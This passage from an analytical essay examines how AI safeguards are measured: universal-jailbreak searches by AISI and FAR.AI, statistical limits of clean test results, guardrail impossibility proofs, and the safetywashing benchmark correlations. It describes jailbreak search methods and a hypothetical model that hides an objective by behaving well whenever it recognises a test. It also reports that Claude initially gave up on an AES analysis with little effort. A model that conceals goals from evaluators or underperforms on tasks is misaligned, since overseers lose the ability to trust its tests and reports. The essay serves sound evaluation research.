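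The 2026 figures are also in hours. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks. *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a summary of OpenAI's system card by the security company Penligent, reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for the next model, GPT-5.6, in every round of testing before launch, some within hours.

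These figures don't form a clean trend, because the models, the requests and the attackers' tools all changed. Hours of work are easier to interpret than a success rate because they describe the effort a real attacker would have to make, but they depend on who does the work. AISI's experts have years of practice, and The Indian Express's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes them using their own software to send a chatbot thousands of prompts. A beginner might need weeks or never succeed. The hours also cover only the first discovery of a jailbreak. Once someone shares a universal jailbreak, others can use it with almost no effort until the developer blocks it.

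Developers sometimes report how much effort they put into searching for attacks themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* reports over 700,000 GPU hours (measured in Nvidia A100 equivalents) of automatic searching for universal jailbreaks, or about 80 years on one such chip. OpenAI also reproduces reported jailbreaks, fixes them and tests again. The hours spent searching don't measure robustness, however. To compare GPT-5.6 with another model, we would need to know what the same search found on both.

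### Dollars per jailbreak

Timm and colleagues measure attack effort in dollars. They count a jailbreak as universal if it works on three quarters of the requests in at least one of their five areas. For each model, they tested 1,000 attacks that a program assembled at random from known techniques and 500 that an experienced red-teamer designed.

Running all 1,500 attacks on all 360 requests would have taken 540,000 prompts per model, so they screened the attacks in stages:

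1. They tried every attack on eight requests in each area and kept it for that area if it worked on at least half.
2. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests, again requiring success on half.
3. They ran the survivors on all 72 requests in the area, with the pass mark at three quarters.

The first stage used 60,000 prompts per model and probably rejected few good attacks. An attack that the judges would pass on exactly three quarters of requests has about a 3% chance of failing this stage through bad luck.

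| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert attacks | Cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The $14,200 figure from *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) is a statistical lower limit, because the search never succeeded on those two models. The other models were cheap to break. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 cost $24 in cyber alone.

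The dollar figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools and tries combinations blindly. Someone without the tools would have to build them first, while an expert would need far fewer tries, so *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* treats the cost as a rough measure of difficulty, not a market price. The ranking is more dependable than the amounts, because the models stayed in the same order when Timm and colleagues calculated the cost in other ways, even though the amounts changed.

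The judges' mistakes also affect the count of universal jailbreaks. False alarms are very unlikely to make an attack look universal, because it would need dozens of them. Missed successes are a bigger problem. If the judges missed 33% of the successes of every attack in biology, even a jailbreak that always worked would score about 67% and fall short of the pass mark. The true counts may therefore be higher, especially in biology. Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on the older Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. Since the same judges recognised the first ten, Grok's biological safeguards have probably improved, but the judges may have missed some universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse.

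Along with the results, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets it if attackers cannot reliably get practical help with weapons of mass casualty or cyberattacks by using any known or easily discovered version of a listed set of jailbreaks. The list covers accessible, mostly public techniques and excludes attacks that adapt to the model's answers. Timm and colleagues based the standard on what other developers already do, so a model that fails is open to attacks that publicly described defences in competing products could have stopped. They recommend several independent layers of defence, such as separate filters on the input and the output, so that an attack has to get past all of them.

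Setting the bar this way makes the standard hard to dismiss as unrealistic. But because the standard depends on current practice, it would be lax in an industry where nobody had good safeguards. It also leaves open the harder question of how much protection is enough. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work, how they compare across models, or how much stronger they should become as models improve.

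### When the measures disagree

GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 look excellent on one measure and vulnerable on another. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in 1,500 attacks on each, but AISI's experts broke both generations, in some cases within hours. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, co-written by one of the FAR.AI researchers, also mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

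The results are compatible because FAR.AI used attacks chosen in advance, while a human red team can study each refusal and change its approach. The two teams may also have tested different versions of the model, because OpenAI fixed the jailbreaks that AISI had reported before launch. FAR.AI's figures better indicate what an impatient attacker using public techniques could do, and AISI's what a skilled team could do.

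Cisco's results contrast just as sharply with FAR.AI's. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026), published two days before FAR.AI's leaderboard, reported attack success rates of up to 88%. Cisco's researchers got past the safeguards of major chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, within five turns of conversation. FAR.AI sent each attack as a single message, at most with follow-ups written in advance, and counted only attacks that worked across most of an area. A model can therefore pass FAR.AI's test and still fail against an attacker who steers the conversation step by step.

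### Models that change without notice

A published image classifier stays the same, so anyone can repeat a test on it years later. Companies change their deployed language models and the filters around them, often without saying so. Rando and colleagues warn that this makes it unclear which version a researcher tested. If a jailbreak stops working, the developer may have made the model more robust or only blocked that prompt.

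SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows how large the changes can be. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, wrote 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless, and regularly runs them on models from ten developers. Between early October and early November 2026, most scores barely changed, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. Two teams that tested that model a month apart could have accurately reported very different over-refusal scores.

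Developers can also update a system before testers can recheck it. After AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours, OpenAI changed them several times. The Decoder reports that AISI couldn't check the final version because of a configuration problem. The six-hour result therefore applies to an earlier version of the safeguards.

One model can have several sets of safeguards at the same time. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compares versions of the same underlying model with different protections. With the outer filters turned off, an early version rarely refused requests for help evading biological screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused them all. The fully protected versions had refused every such request from the start, so testing only the finished product would have missed the weakness.

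## What does a test that finds no failure prove?

FAR.AI's program assembled 1,000 attacks at random, and none was a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. This result puts an upper limit on how often attacks assembled that way succeed. It is much weaker evidence about attackers who choose their attacks, and it doesn't show that no working attack exists.

### The rule of three

Suppose each try independently has a probability p of exposing a failure. The chance that n tries all expose nothing is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that still fits a clean result reasonably well, set this chance to 5%:

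(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, n tries would expose at least one failure more than 95% of the time. A tester who finds none can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. For 1,000 attacks, this limit is 0.3%. The true rate may be far lower, but no number of tries without a failure brings the limit down to zero.

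Medicine has used this rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) addressed it to surgeons who claimed that their operations had caused no deaths or complications. After 100 operations without a complication, the risk could still be 3%. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators expect the same calculation when a side effect doesn't appear in a trial. The calculation also applies to subgroups such as elderly patients, whose limit is higher because there are fewer of them in the trial. Likewise, if only 60 of the 1,000 attacks were in a foreign language, the limit for foreign-language attacks would be 5%.

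The limit also depends on the judges. If they overlooked half of all universal jailbreaks, 1,000 clean results would support a limit of only 0.6%.

### Random attacks and chosen attacks

The 0.3% limit applies to the mix of attacks that the program draws from. Suppose one attack always works, but the program assembles it only once in 100,000 tries. A run of 1,000 random attacks has a 99% chance of missing it. The limit is still correct, since only 0.001% of the program's attacks succeed, but a person who knows about that attack can use it and succeed every time. Likewise, the expert's attacks on Grok 4.5 did so much better than the random ones because the expert chose them.

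Even a few attackers can cause most of the harm. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, show that the expected loss per use is at least

α × σ × λ

where α is the share of uses that come from attackers, σ is the chance that an attacker succeeds, and λ is the smallest loss a success causes. Suppose a filter lets through a forbidden answer in one ordinary use in a million. If one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker, and attackers succeed half the time, they get a forbidden answer in one use in 20,000. Attackers then cause about 50 times as many failures as everyone else, and a test on ordinary conversations would miss nearly all of them.

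In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compared two common lists of harmful test prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 questions that real users asked chatbots. Prompts in the lists scored about 0.18 for similarity to one another but less than 0.06 for similarity to the real questions. This low similarity doesn't make the lists bad tests, because most of those users weren't attackers. A comparison with real attacks would be more useful, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

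Prompts on such lists also tend to resemble one another because their writers reuse templates. If a model refuses one version of a request, it will probably refuse the next, so the second refusal adds little evidence. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. If AdvBench had ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, its 520 prompts would provide about as much evidence as 274 independent ones, and the 3/n limit would rise from about 0.6% to 1.1%.

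### How much evidence a clean result gives

Kaur also calculates how far a clean result should change a tester's mind. The tester compares two hypotheses: that the model gives harmful answers at some rate p, and that it does so at half that rate. The chance of a clean result under the higher rate, divided by its chance under the lower rate, is

Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

The new odds of the higher rate are the earlier odds multiplied by Λ. Suppose the tester first considers the two rates equally likely, then finds no failures in all 520 AdvBench prompts. If p is 1%, Λ is 0.07, and the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If p is 0.1%, Λ is 0.77, and the probability falls only to 44%.

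| Harm rate p | Chance that 520 prompts find nothing | Prompts needed to cut that chance to 5% | Prompts needed to cut the odds 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 2,995 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 29,956 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 299,572 | 921,028 |

A regulator might want the 100-fold reduction if releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. About 900 prompts are then enough for harms at a rate of 1%, but rare harms need far more than the 2,100 prompts in the largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined.

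Kaur says clean results cannot certify a system below a certain harm rate. With 100,000 independent trials, that limit is about one in 72,000, below which a clean result can't even halve the odds. The mathematics is right, but the 100,000 is an assumption about budgets, and ten times as many trials would lower the limit tenfold.

The paper's claim that, for common harms, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure is also misleading. It sounds as if the clean result should outweigh the failure when the two conflict, but at a harm rate of 1% they don't conflict. A 1% rate predicts about five harmful answers in 520 and a 0.5% rate predicts about 2.6, so a single harmful answer also favours the lower rate. Kaur notes this reversal in the body of the paper but not in the abstract. Where one answer could do great damage, a single confirmed failure is enough to prove that the model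 can give it.

The paper is more useful on expert attacks. An expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the reply to the last, has run one trial, not 100, because the messages aren't independent. But one trial can be strong evidence. In an invented example, a red team would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to lower the odds as much at a harm rate of 0.1%. If the team would also break 85% of acceptable models, failing to break the new one would lower the odds by only a third.

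Testers therefore need to know how often their method works on a model they already know is unsafe. FAR.AI's results partly provide this, because the random search did break Grok 4.5. The search's failure to break two other models is better evidence of their robustness than if it had never broken any model.

### What rules ask evaluators to verify

Some properties may leave no trace in a model's answers. Suppose a model has a hidden objective, a goal that it conceals, and behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. It will pass every test it recognises, and so will a model that behaves well because it has no such goal. Λ is then 1, however many prompts the tester sends, and a clean result is no evidence about whether the model has a hidden objective.

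This is the central argument of Seth and Sankarapu's *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026). They listed 21 laws, standards and voluntary frameworks, and compared the access to a model that each one's evidence requires with the access that outside evaluators normally get. The lowest level of access is asking the model questions, and higher levels include reading its internal values and its weights. They call any shortfall in access the audit gap, and all seven of their main cases had one for at least one kind of claim.

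The argument about hidden objectives is sound if a model conceals its objective perfectly. But if the model slipped once in 1,000 tests on average, and the evaluators could recognise a slip, 3,000 tests would have a 95% chance of catching at least one.

The survey is weaker than the argument. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal texts, and they inferred what some of the rules require. California's SB-53, as they describe it, requires developers to publish a report on how they assess catastrophic risks and to disclose serious incidents within 15 days. They give the law their worst rating because they reason that such a report is meaningful only if developers can establish that hidden objectives are absent. Only two other entries got that rating, and one is a bill that the governor vetoed. Their estimate of evaluators' access comes from agreements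 made in 2024 and 2025, so it may be out of date.

They also concede that part of the gap may be deliberate. Many of these rules require a company to follow a careful process and keep records, without requiring proof of the outcome. The survey therefore doesn't establish that governments generally demand the impossible, but it gives good reason not to treat compliance with such rules as proof that a company's model has no hidden objectives.

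As a remedy, Seth and Sankarapu want evaluators to look inside the model as well. One tool is a probe, a simple classifier that reads the numbers a model computes internally. In research they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But the researchers set up the deception themselves and knew which answers were deceptive. When a probe finds nothing in a new model, evaluators still have to consider what deception it could have missed. Seth and Sankarapu therefore propose combining probes with two other kinds of internal evidence. They say governments should ask developers for narrower claims if independent evaluators can't reproduce the results.

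### A proof about guardrails

In June 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are the rules and filters that decide which requests a model may answer. The proof, in Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), adapts Gödel's theorem that any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some truths unproved.

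It assumes that prompts can have any length and that computing power is unlimited. The policy blocks infinitely many prompts, since adding a harmless sentence to a forbidden prompt gives a longer forbidden prompt. A checker accepts a statement only if it is true and has a proof that the checker can verify. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Pick a large number n, and consider the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits", where x is a blocked prompt.
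2. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true for infinitely many blocked prompts.
3. Suppose the checker could verify a proof of the statement for at least one blocked prompt. A search program could then go through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, and output the first x for which the checker accepts a proof.
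4. This search program is short. If n is a million, writing n down takes 20 bits. If the other instructions take 10,000 bits, the whole program has 10,020.
5. A program of 10,020 bits therefore outputs x, although the checker has accepted a proof that every such program is longer than a million bits. This is a contradiction, so the checker can't verify the statement for any blocked prompt.

So for any given checker, there are some truths about blocked prompts that it cannot establish. But those truths concern the length of programs, not whether a prompt is harmful or gets past the guardrails, and the policy blocks every prompt in the argument by definition. Vassilev concludes from the theorem that some prompts will evade any policy, but does not prove that step. A filter that rejects every prompt is useless, but it is a counterexample because the theorem applies to it and nothing gets past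 it.

Vassilev's version for prompts of limited length has a further gap. In one of its two cases, the statement about program length is false, so a checker's inability to prove it is not a flaw.

Amer and colleagues prove a more careful result about exact guards, which block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one. For a model that can produce any finite text, an exact guard exists only if an algorithm can decide whether any given text is forbidden. Such an algorithm exists for a list of banned phrases, but not for a rule against programs that delete a user's files. Given any program Q, we can write a new program that runs Q in isolation and then deletes the files. The new program breaks the rule only if Q finishes, so an exact guard could tell whether any program will ever finish. Mathematicians have long known that no algorithm can do this.

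The result has several limits. A guard can still block every forbidden output if it also blocks some harmless ones. Real models have a maximum output length, so a complete list of forbidden outputs exists in principle, though nobody could write it down. A monitor can also stop a running program just before it deletes a file, which is much easier than predicting the deletion from the code.

Neither paper shows how often guardrails fail or how much effort an attack takes. For comparison, the correct key to an encrypted message always exists, but an attacker who has to guess a 128-bit key needs about 2^127 tries on average, far more than any computer can make. Vassilev acknowledges that the proof doesn't give attackers a method. NIST says the practical aim is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have.

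### Two years of review, then 60 hours

Cost depends on who is attacking, as a recent case in cryptography shows. HAWK, a method for signing digital documents that was designed to resist quantum computers, had survived two rounds of expert review over two years in a NIST contest to choose new standards. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, then found a much faster attack in 60 hours for about $100,000. The researcher was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly helped manage the project.

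The attack uses a symmetry in HAWK's mathematical structure. Earlier work had proved that such a symmetry would make an attack possible if someone could find it efficiently, but nobody had shown whether HAWK had one that an attacker could use. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected work from 2^64 steps to 2^38, or from about 585 years to less than five minutes at a billion steps per second. Larger versions are still impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to regain their intended strength, which removes much of HAWK's appeal. Nobody was using HAWK yet. The Hacker News (2026) reports that its designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme the day after Anthropic published the attack.

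The two years of review did provide evidence, but only about the people and tools that took part. The result of a test also depends on how hard the attacker tries. Anthropic also had Claude study weakened versions of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. In the first runs, Claude reported that there was nothing to find, because it assumed the problem was impossible and barely tried. After the researcher told it to look for new ideas, it found an attack on a version with seven of the usual ten rounds that was 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one. Someone who had stopped after the first runs could have reported that one of the strongest models available found no attack.

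The full AES cipher is still unbroken, which is now better evidence that it is secure because a stronger attacker has studied it. We can't tell from HAWK alone how often expert review misses a serious flaw, because Anthropic doesn't report how many schemes the model studied without finding one.

### Claims with a stated attacker and budget

Testers can avoid most of these problems by claiming only what their tests showed. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that its search found no universal jailbreak for the two best models below an estimated $14,000, rather than calling them unbreakable. Because it states the amount, readers can see that the result is little reassurance against someone with $100,000, the cost of the HAWK attack.

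Amer and colleagues recommend that a policy state the acceptable error rate, the kind of use it covers and the attacker it assumes. For FAR.AI's random search, a suitable claim might be: "In July 2026, we assembled 1,000 attacks at random from known techniques, and none was a universal jailbreak for this version of the model. We are 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of attacks assembled this way are universal jailbreaks for it."

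Developers seldom report enough detail for a claim like this. Kaur reviewed nine of their public reports and found only one result with both an exact number of harmful answers and an exact number of tries. Even exact numbers can be ambiguous. Anthropic's report on Claude 2 lists four failures on 328 prompts, but the model had answered each prompt five times. Readers can calculate the share of prompts that led to failures, but not the share of the 1,640 answers that were harmful.

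Any such claim becomes less reliable as attackers improve, so testing has to continue after release. NIST recommends that red teams keep searching for new attacks, that developers update the guardrails against each one, and that organisations prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The 3/n limit applies only to the version that the testers attacked, so after a major change they need to run the old attacks again as well as new ones.

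### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Suppose a company claims that its chatbot won't give anyone serious help with a biological weapon. The company might support this with tests of what the model knows, attacks on its safeguards, and records of how quickly staff detect and ban people who misuse it. Weak evidence of one kind can matter less if the other evidence is strong.

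The calculation depends on whether the protections fail independently. If safeguards stop 99% of attackers and monitoring catches 99% of the rest, one attacker in 10,000 gets through. But if the trick that defeats the safeguards also hides the conversation from the monitor, the figure could be close to one in 100. Similarly, if a model behaves differently whenever it recognises a test, every test of its behaviour may be misleading for the same reason. Kaur suggests that a safety case shouldn't claim more confidence than its combined evidence can support, but hasn't worked out how to add up different kinds of evidence.

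Some safety cases are based on the claim that even a model with harmful goals couldn't do much damage, because other systems limit and check its actions. Seth and Sankarapu regard this approach as useful, but point out that it shows the risk is low as long as the controls hold and leaves open whether the model has a hidden objective.

Supporters of safety cases point to aviation and medical devices, where regulators already act on estimated probabilities of failure. Seth and Sankarapu reply that in those fields engineers know the main ways their products fail, and physics or chemistry limits the conditions the products will meet. Nothing comparable limits what people can ask a language model to do.

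## Do better scores reflect safety work or stronger models?

Even a carefully worded test result doesn't show why a score improved. The developer may have worked on safety or just trained a stronger model that does better on most tests. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks it examined rise with general ability. Resistance to jailbreaks does not, so a gain there is better evidence of safety work.

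### Accuracy on unfamiliar data

The same question came up earlier in research on distribution shift. ImageNet-C, a benchmark from 2019, applies 15 kinds of damage to the ImageNet test photographs, such as noise, blur, fog and heavy JPEG compression, each at five strengths. WILDS, from 2021, collects ten datasets with shifts that arise in practice. In one, a classifier that has learned to find tumours in tissue slides from several hospitals is tested on slides from another hospital. In another, a classifier has to identify animals in pictures from cameras in new places.

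A model can do better on such tests just by being a better classifier. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) therefore defines the effective robustness of a model f as

ρ(f) = accuracy on shifted data − β(accuracy on ordinary data)

Here β is the accuracy on shifted data expected of a standard model with the same accuracy on ordinary data. Researchers estimate it by fitting a curve to the results of many standard models.

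Suppose the curve is β(x) = 1.2x − 30, with accuracy in percent.

| Model | Ordinary data | Shifted data | Expected on shifted data | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 54% | 54% | 0 |
| B | 80% | 66% | 66% | 0 |
| C | 70% | 60% | 54% | 6 points |
| D | 65% | 54% | 48% | 6 points |

Model B beats model A by 12 points on shifted data, and its accuracy drops by 14 points between the two tests, compared with 16 for A. But B has no effective robustness, because any standard model with 80% accuracy on ordinary data would have done as well on shifted data. Model C does have effective robustness, because it does better on shifted data than a standard model with the same accuracy on ordinary data would.

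Effective robustness isn't enough by itself. Model D has the same effective robustness as C, but it classifies no more shifted images correctly than A does, and fewer ordinary ones. The paper therefore also uses relative robustness, the change in accuracy on shifted images that a training technique produces. Few of the 204 models in its collection had much effective robustness, and none scored highly on both measures.

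Large pretrained models have since closed much of the gap on some of these tests. In 2021, OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. CLIP and an older network, ResNet-101, both got 76.2% of ordinary ImageNet pictures right. On drawings of the same objects, ResNet-101 got 25.2% right and CLIP got 60.2%, so accuracy fell by 51 points for ResNet-101 and 16 for CLIP. Higher accuracy on ordinary pictures can't explain CLIP's smaller drop, since the two models scored the same on them.

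It is less clear that CLIP handles unfamiliar pictures better. The web is full of drawings, so they were probably much more familiar to CLIP than to a network trained mainly on photographs. Adapting CLIP to ImageNet also raised its accuracy on ImageNet by about nine points but slightly lowered its average accuracy on shifted data. Training on web images may help less with tissue slides from a new hospital, because the web has far fewer slides than drawings.

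### A capability score for language models

Ren and colleagues extended this idea from image shifts to safety benchmarks in general. They first needed one number for a language model's overall ability, which they got as follows:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of ability, including MMLU, mathematics problems and common-sense questions.
2. They rescaled each test to have the same average and spread, so that no test counted for more just because its scores varied more.
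3. They calculated a weighted sum of the 12 scores for each model, with weights chosen to make the sums differ as much as possible between models. Statisticians call this the first principal component.

This one number accounts for 70.8% of the variation in all 12 tests. It ranges from −7.56 for a small Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

They then compared the ranking by ability with the ranking on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's correlation:

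1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. Suppose four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on ability and 1, 2, 4, 3 on safety. The last two differences are both 1, so the sum of squares is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8, or 80%. Identical rankings give 100%, and exactly opposite ones give −100%.

For comparison, two ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. Ren and colleagues regard correlations below 40% as low. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means safer behaviour.

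| Family | Benchmark | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | MT-Bench; Chatbot Arena | 78.7%; 62.1% |
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Moral behaviour | MACHIAVELLI; sycophancy | −49.9%; −66.8% |
| Bias | Three tests | −37.3% to 33.2% |
| Common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Supervising work people can't easily check | GPQA; QuALITY | 77.7%; 88.8% |
| Calibration | Brier score; RMS calibration error | 95.5%; 20.1% |
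| Fixed adversarial text | ANLI; AdvGLUE; AdvGLUE++ | 81.5%; 65.5%; 45.8% |
| Jailbreaks | Human-written; TAP; GCG | −31.4%; −42.8%; −28.4% |
| Images | ImageNet-A; PGD at 8/255 | 97.9%; −41.8% |
| Knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | WMDP | −81.1% to −87.5% |

(For calibration and images, the comparison is with ordinary accuracy instead of the 12-test score.)

Scores on knowledge tests, including tests of ethical knowledge, mostly rise with model ability, but scores on behaviour tests often don't. The stronger models were better at recognising wrong acts, but they were also more likely to repeat users' opinions back to them.

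AdvGLUE shows that an adversarial test can turn into an ability test. It adds typos, changes words and rewrites sentences in ordinary language questions to fool BERT, a language model from 2018. Scores on the original questions have a 61.7% correlation with ability, and scores on the altered ones have a 65.5% correlation, so the altered questions no longer measure anything separate from ability. The same has happened to ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that once fooled image classifiers. A model's accuracy on ordinary photographs now almost completely determines its rank on ImageNet-A.

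Greater capability alone should be less effective against attacks that search for weaknesses in each model. The jailbreak results are consistent with this, but they don't show that stronger models are easier to jailbreak. With 26 unrelated models, chance alone could easily produce a correlation between about −39% and 39%, and the range is probably wider here because many of the models are closely related.

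The −41.8% correlation for PGD on images may also partly reflect the choice of networks. It was calculated from more than 60 adversarially trained networks, many of which shared one design and differed only in the perturbation budget used in training. A larger training budget usually makes a network more robust but less accurate, so comparing networks that differ only in budget would give a negative correlation even if better designs were also more robust.

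### Two ways to score calibration

The calibration results show how much can depend on the choice of formula. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Ren and colleagues split the Brier score, a common measure where lower is better, into two parts:

(confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

with each part averaged over the levels of confidence. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and is right 60% of the time. Its calibration is perfect, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Another is always 85% confident and is right 95% of the time. Its calibration is off by ten points, but its score is 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0575, which looks much better.

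RMS calibration error measures only how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, so a model gets no credit for being more accurate. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, which makes it misleading for ranking different models on calibration. It is still useful for comparing two calibration methods on the same model, where accuracy hardly changes.

### If a stronger model solves the problem

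Users benefit when a model stops repeating common misconceptions, even if safety research didn't cause the improvement. If greater ability solves a safety problem, a high correlation between ability and safety scores is good news.

Ren and colleagues accept much of this. They expect such problems to shrink as models improve, and conclude that safety researchers should work on those that will remain. They would welcome a technique that made robustness rise with ability, because researchers could then move on to something else. They object when developers present an ordinary gain in ability as safety work. They also point out that greater ability brings new dangers. The WMDP results show that models with more general knowledge also know more that would help someone build a weapon, so a model can become more truthful and more dangerous at the same time.

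That is a good way to decide what to work on, but the correlations don't show which problems greater ability will solve. They compare rankings, so a benchmark could have a correlation of 90% even if the best model scored far too low for safe use. Scores might also correlate with ability partly because the strongest models had the most safety training, since the companies with the most computing power can usually afford the most safety work.

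Researchers could also keep using these benchmarks but compare safety methods only on the same model. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers would follow such a rule for long. Early work on damaged images proposed scores that corrected for ordinary accuracy, but later papers returned to uncorrected scores. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions with clear answers as a contrast to its ambiguous ones. Scores on the clear questions mainly reflect ability, with which they have a correlation of 76.8%, but Google DeepMind reported them as a safety result.

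A later contest supports the jailbreak result. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reports that nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attacks on agents built from 22 models in the spring of 2025. The contest's organisers found little connection between security and a model's size, general ability or thinking time. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small and fairly old model, was among the hardest to break. Every model failed at least once in each of the four categories of attack.

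### Computing power for attack and defence

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of size more directly in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They attacked Pythia models with up to 12 billion weights and Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion. Most of the tasks were simple classifications, such as deciding whether an email is spam, so a program could check the answers and even very small models could do them.

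Their main attack, GCG, adds ten tokens to the end of the text. In each round, it uses the gradient to shortlist replacements for single tokens, tests them and keeps the best. With more rounds, the attack takes more computing and succeeds more often.

Size alone did not reliably protect models. On film reviews, the GCG attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But on spam, a model with more than 50 times as many weights as another was the easier of the two to fool, and on a task about word length size made no difference. An earlier version of the work, *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* (Howe, Zajac and colleagues), found that starting from a different snapshot from late in the same model's training could change its robustness as much as a tenfold change in size.

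The results were much more regular once the researchers used adversarial training, adding successful attacks to the training data in rounds. Larger models became robust after seeing fewer attacks than smaller ones. But each training step takes more computing for a larger model, so smaller models gained more robustness for the same amount of computing.

Larger models also generalised better from one attack to another. Howe and colleagues trained some models only against random tokens and then attacked them with GCG. For models with more than 100 million weights, GCG's success rate fell below 25% after four rounds of training. Against the best of the smaller models, GCG still succeeded about 70% of the time after ten rounds.

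To see who benefits when both sides spend more, Howe and colleagues measured how much computing an attacker needs to keep a fixed success rate, such as 2%, as the defender trains for longer. On a graph with logarithmic scales the results lie close to a straight line, which means that

attacker's computing = c × (defender's computing)^s

where s is the slope of the line and c depends on the model. If s were 1, an attacker would have to double their spending whenever the defender did. Suppose s is 0.5. When the defender doubles their spending, the attacker needs only 2^0.5, or about 1.41, times as much as before. If the attacker doubles their spending as well, they have more than they need and will succeed more often.

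The slope was below 1 for every model size in the study, so the attacker gains when both sides scale up compute equally. But c was higher for larger models, so attacking them took more compute after the same amount of defensive training. If that continues, attacking a large enough model could take more compute than defending it. This is a projection from fairly small models and short meaningless suffixes, and it may not apply to a person who talks a chatbot into helping. The comparison also leaves out that one round of training protects a model against many attackers, while this version of GCG has to start again for each text.

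In the experiments, a small model with adversarial training was more robust than a large one without it, so the difference came from safety work rather than model size. The larger model was a better starting point, but it still needed the training.

### Unfamiliar inputs, exploration and side effects

Progress is harder to measure on some other near-term problems, such as detecting unfamiliar inputs. If a skin-cancer classifier receives a photograph of a shoe, it should report that the picture is unlike its training data. Researchers usually score a detector by AUROC, the probability that it rates a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector gives 100%.

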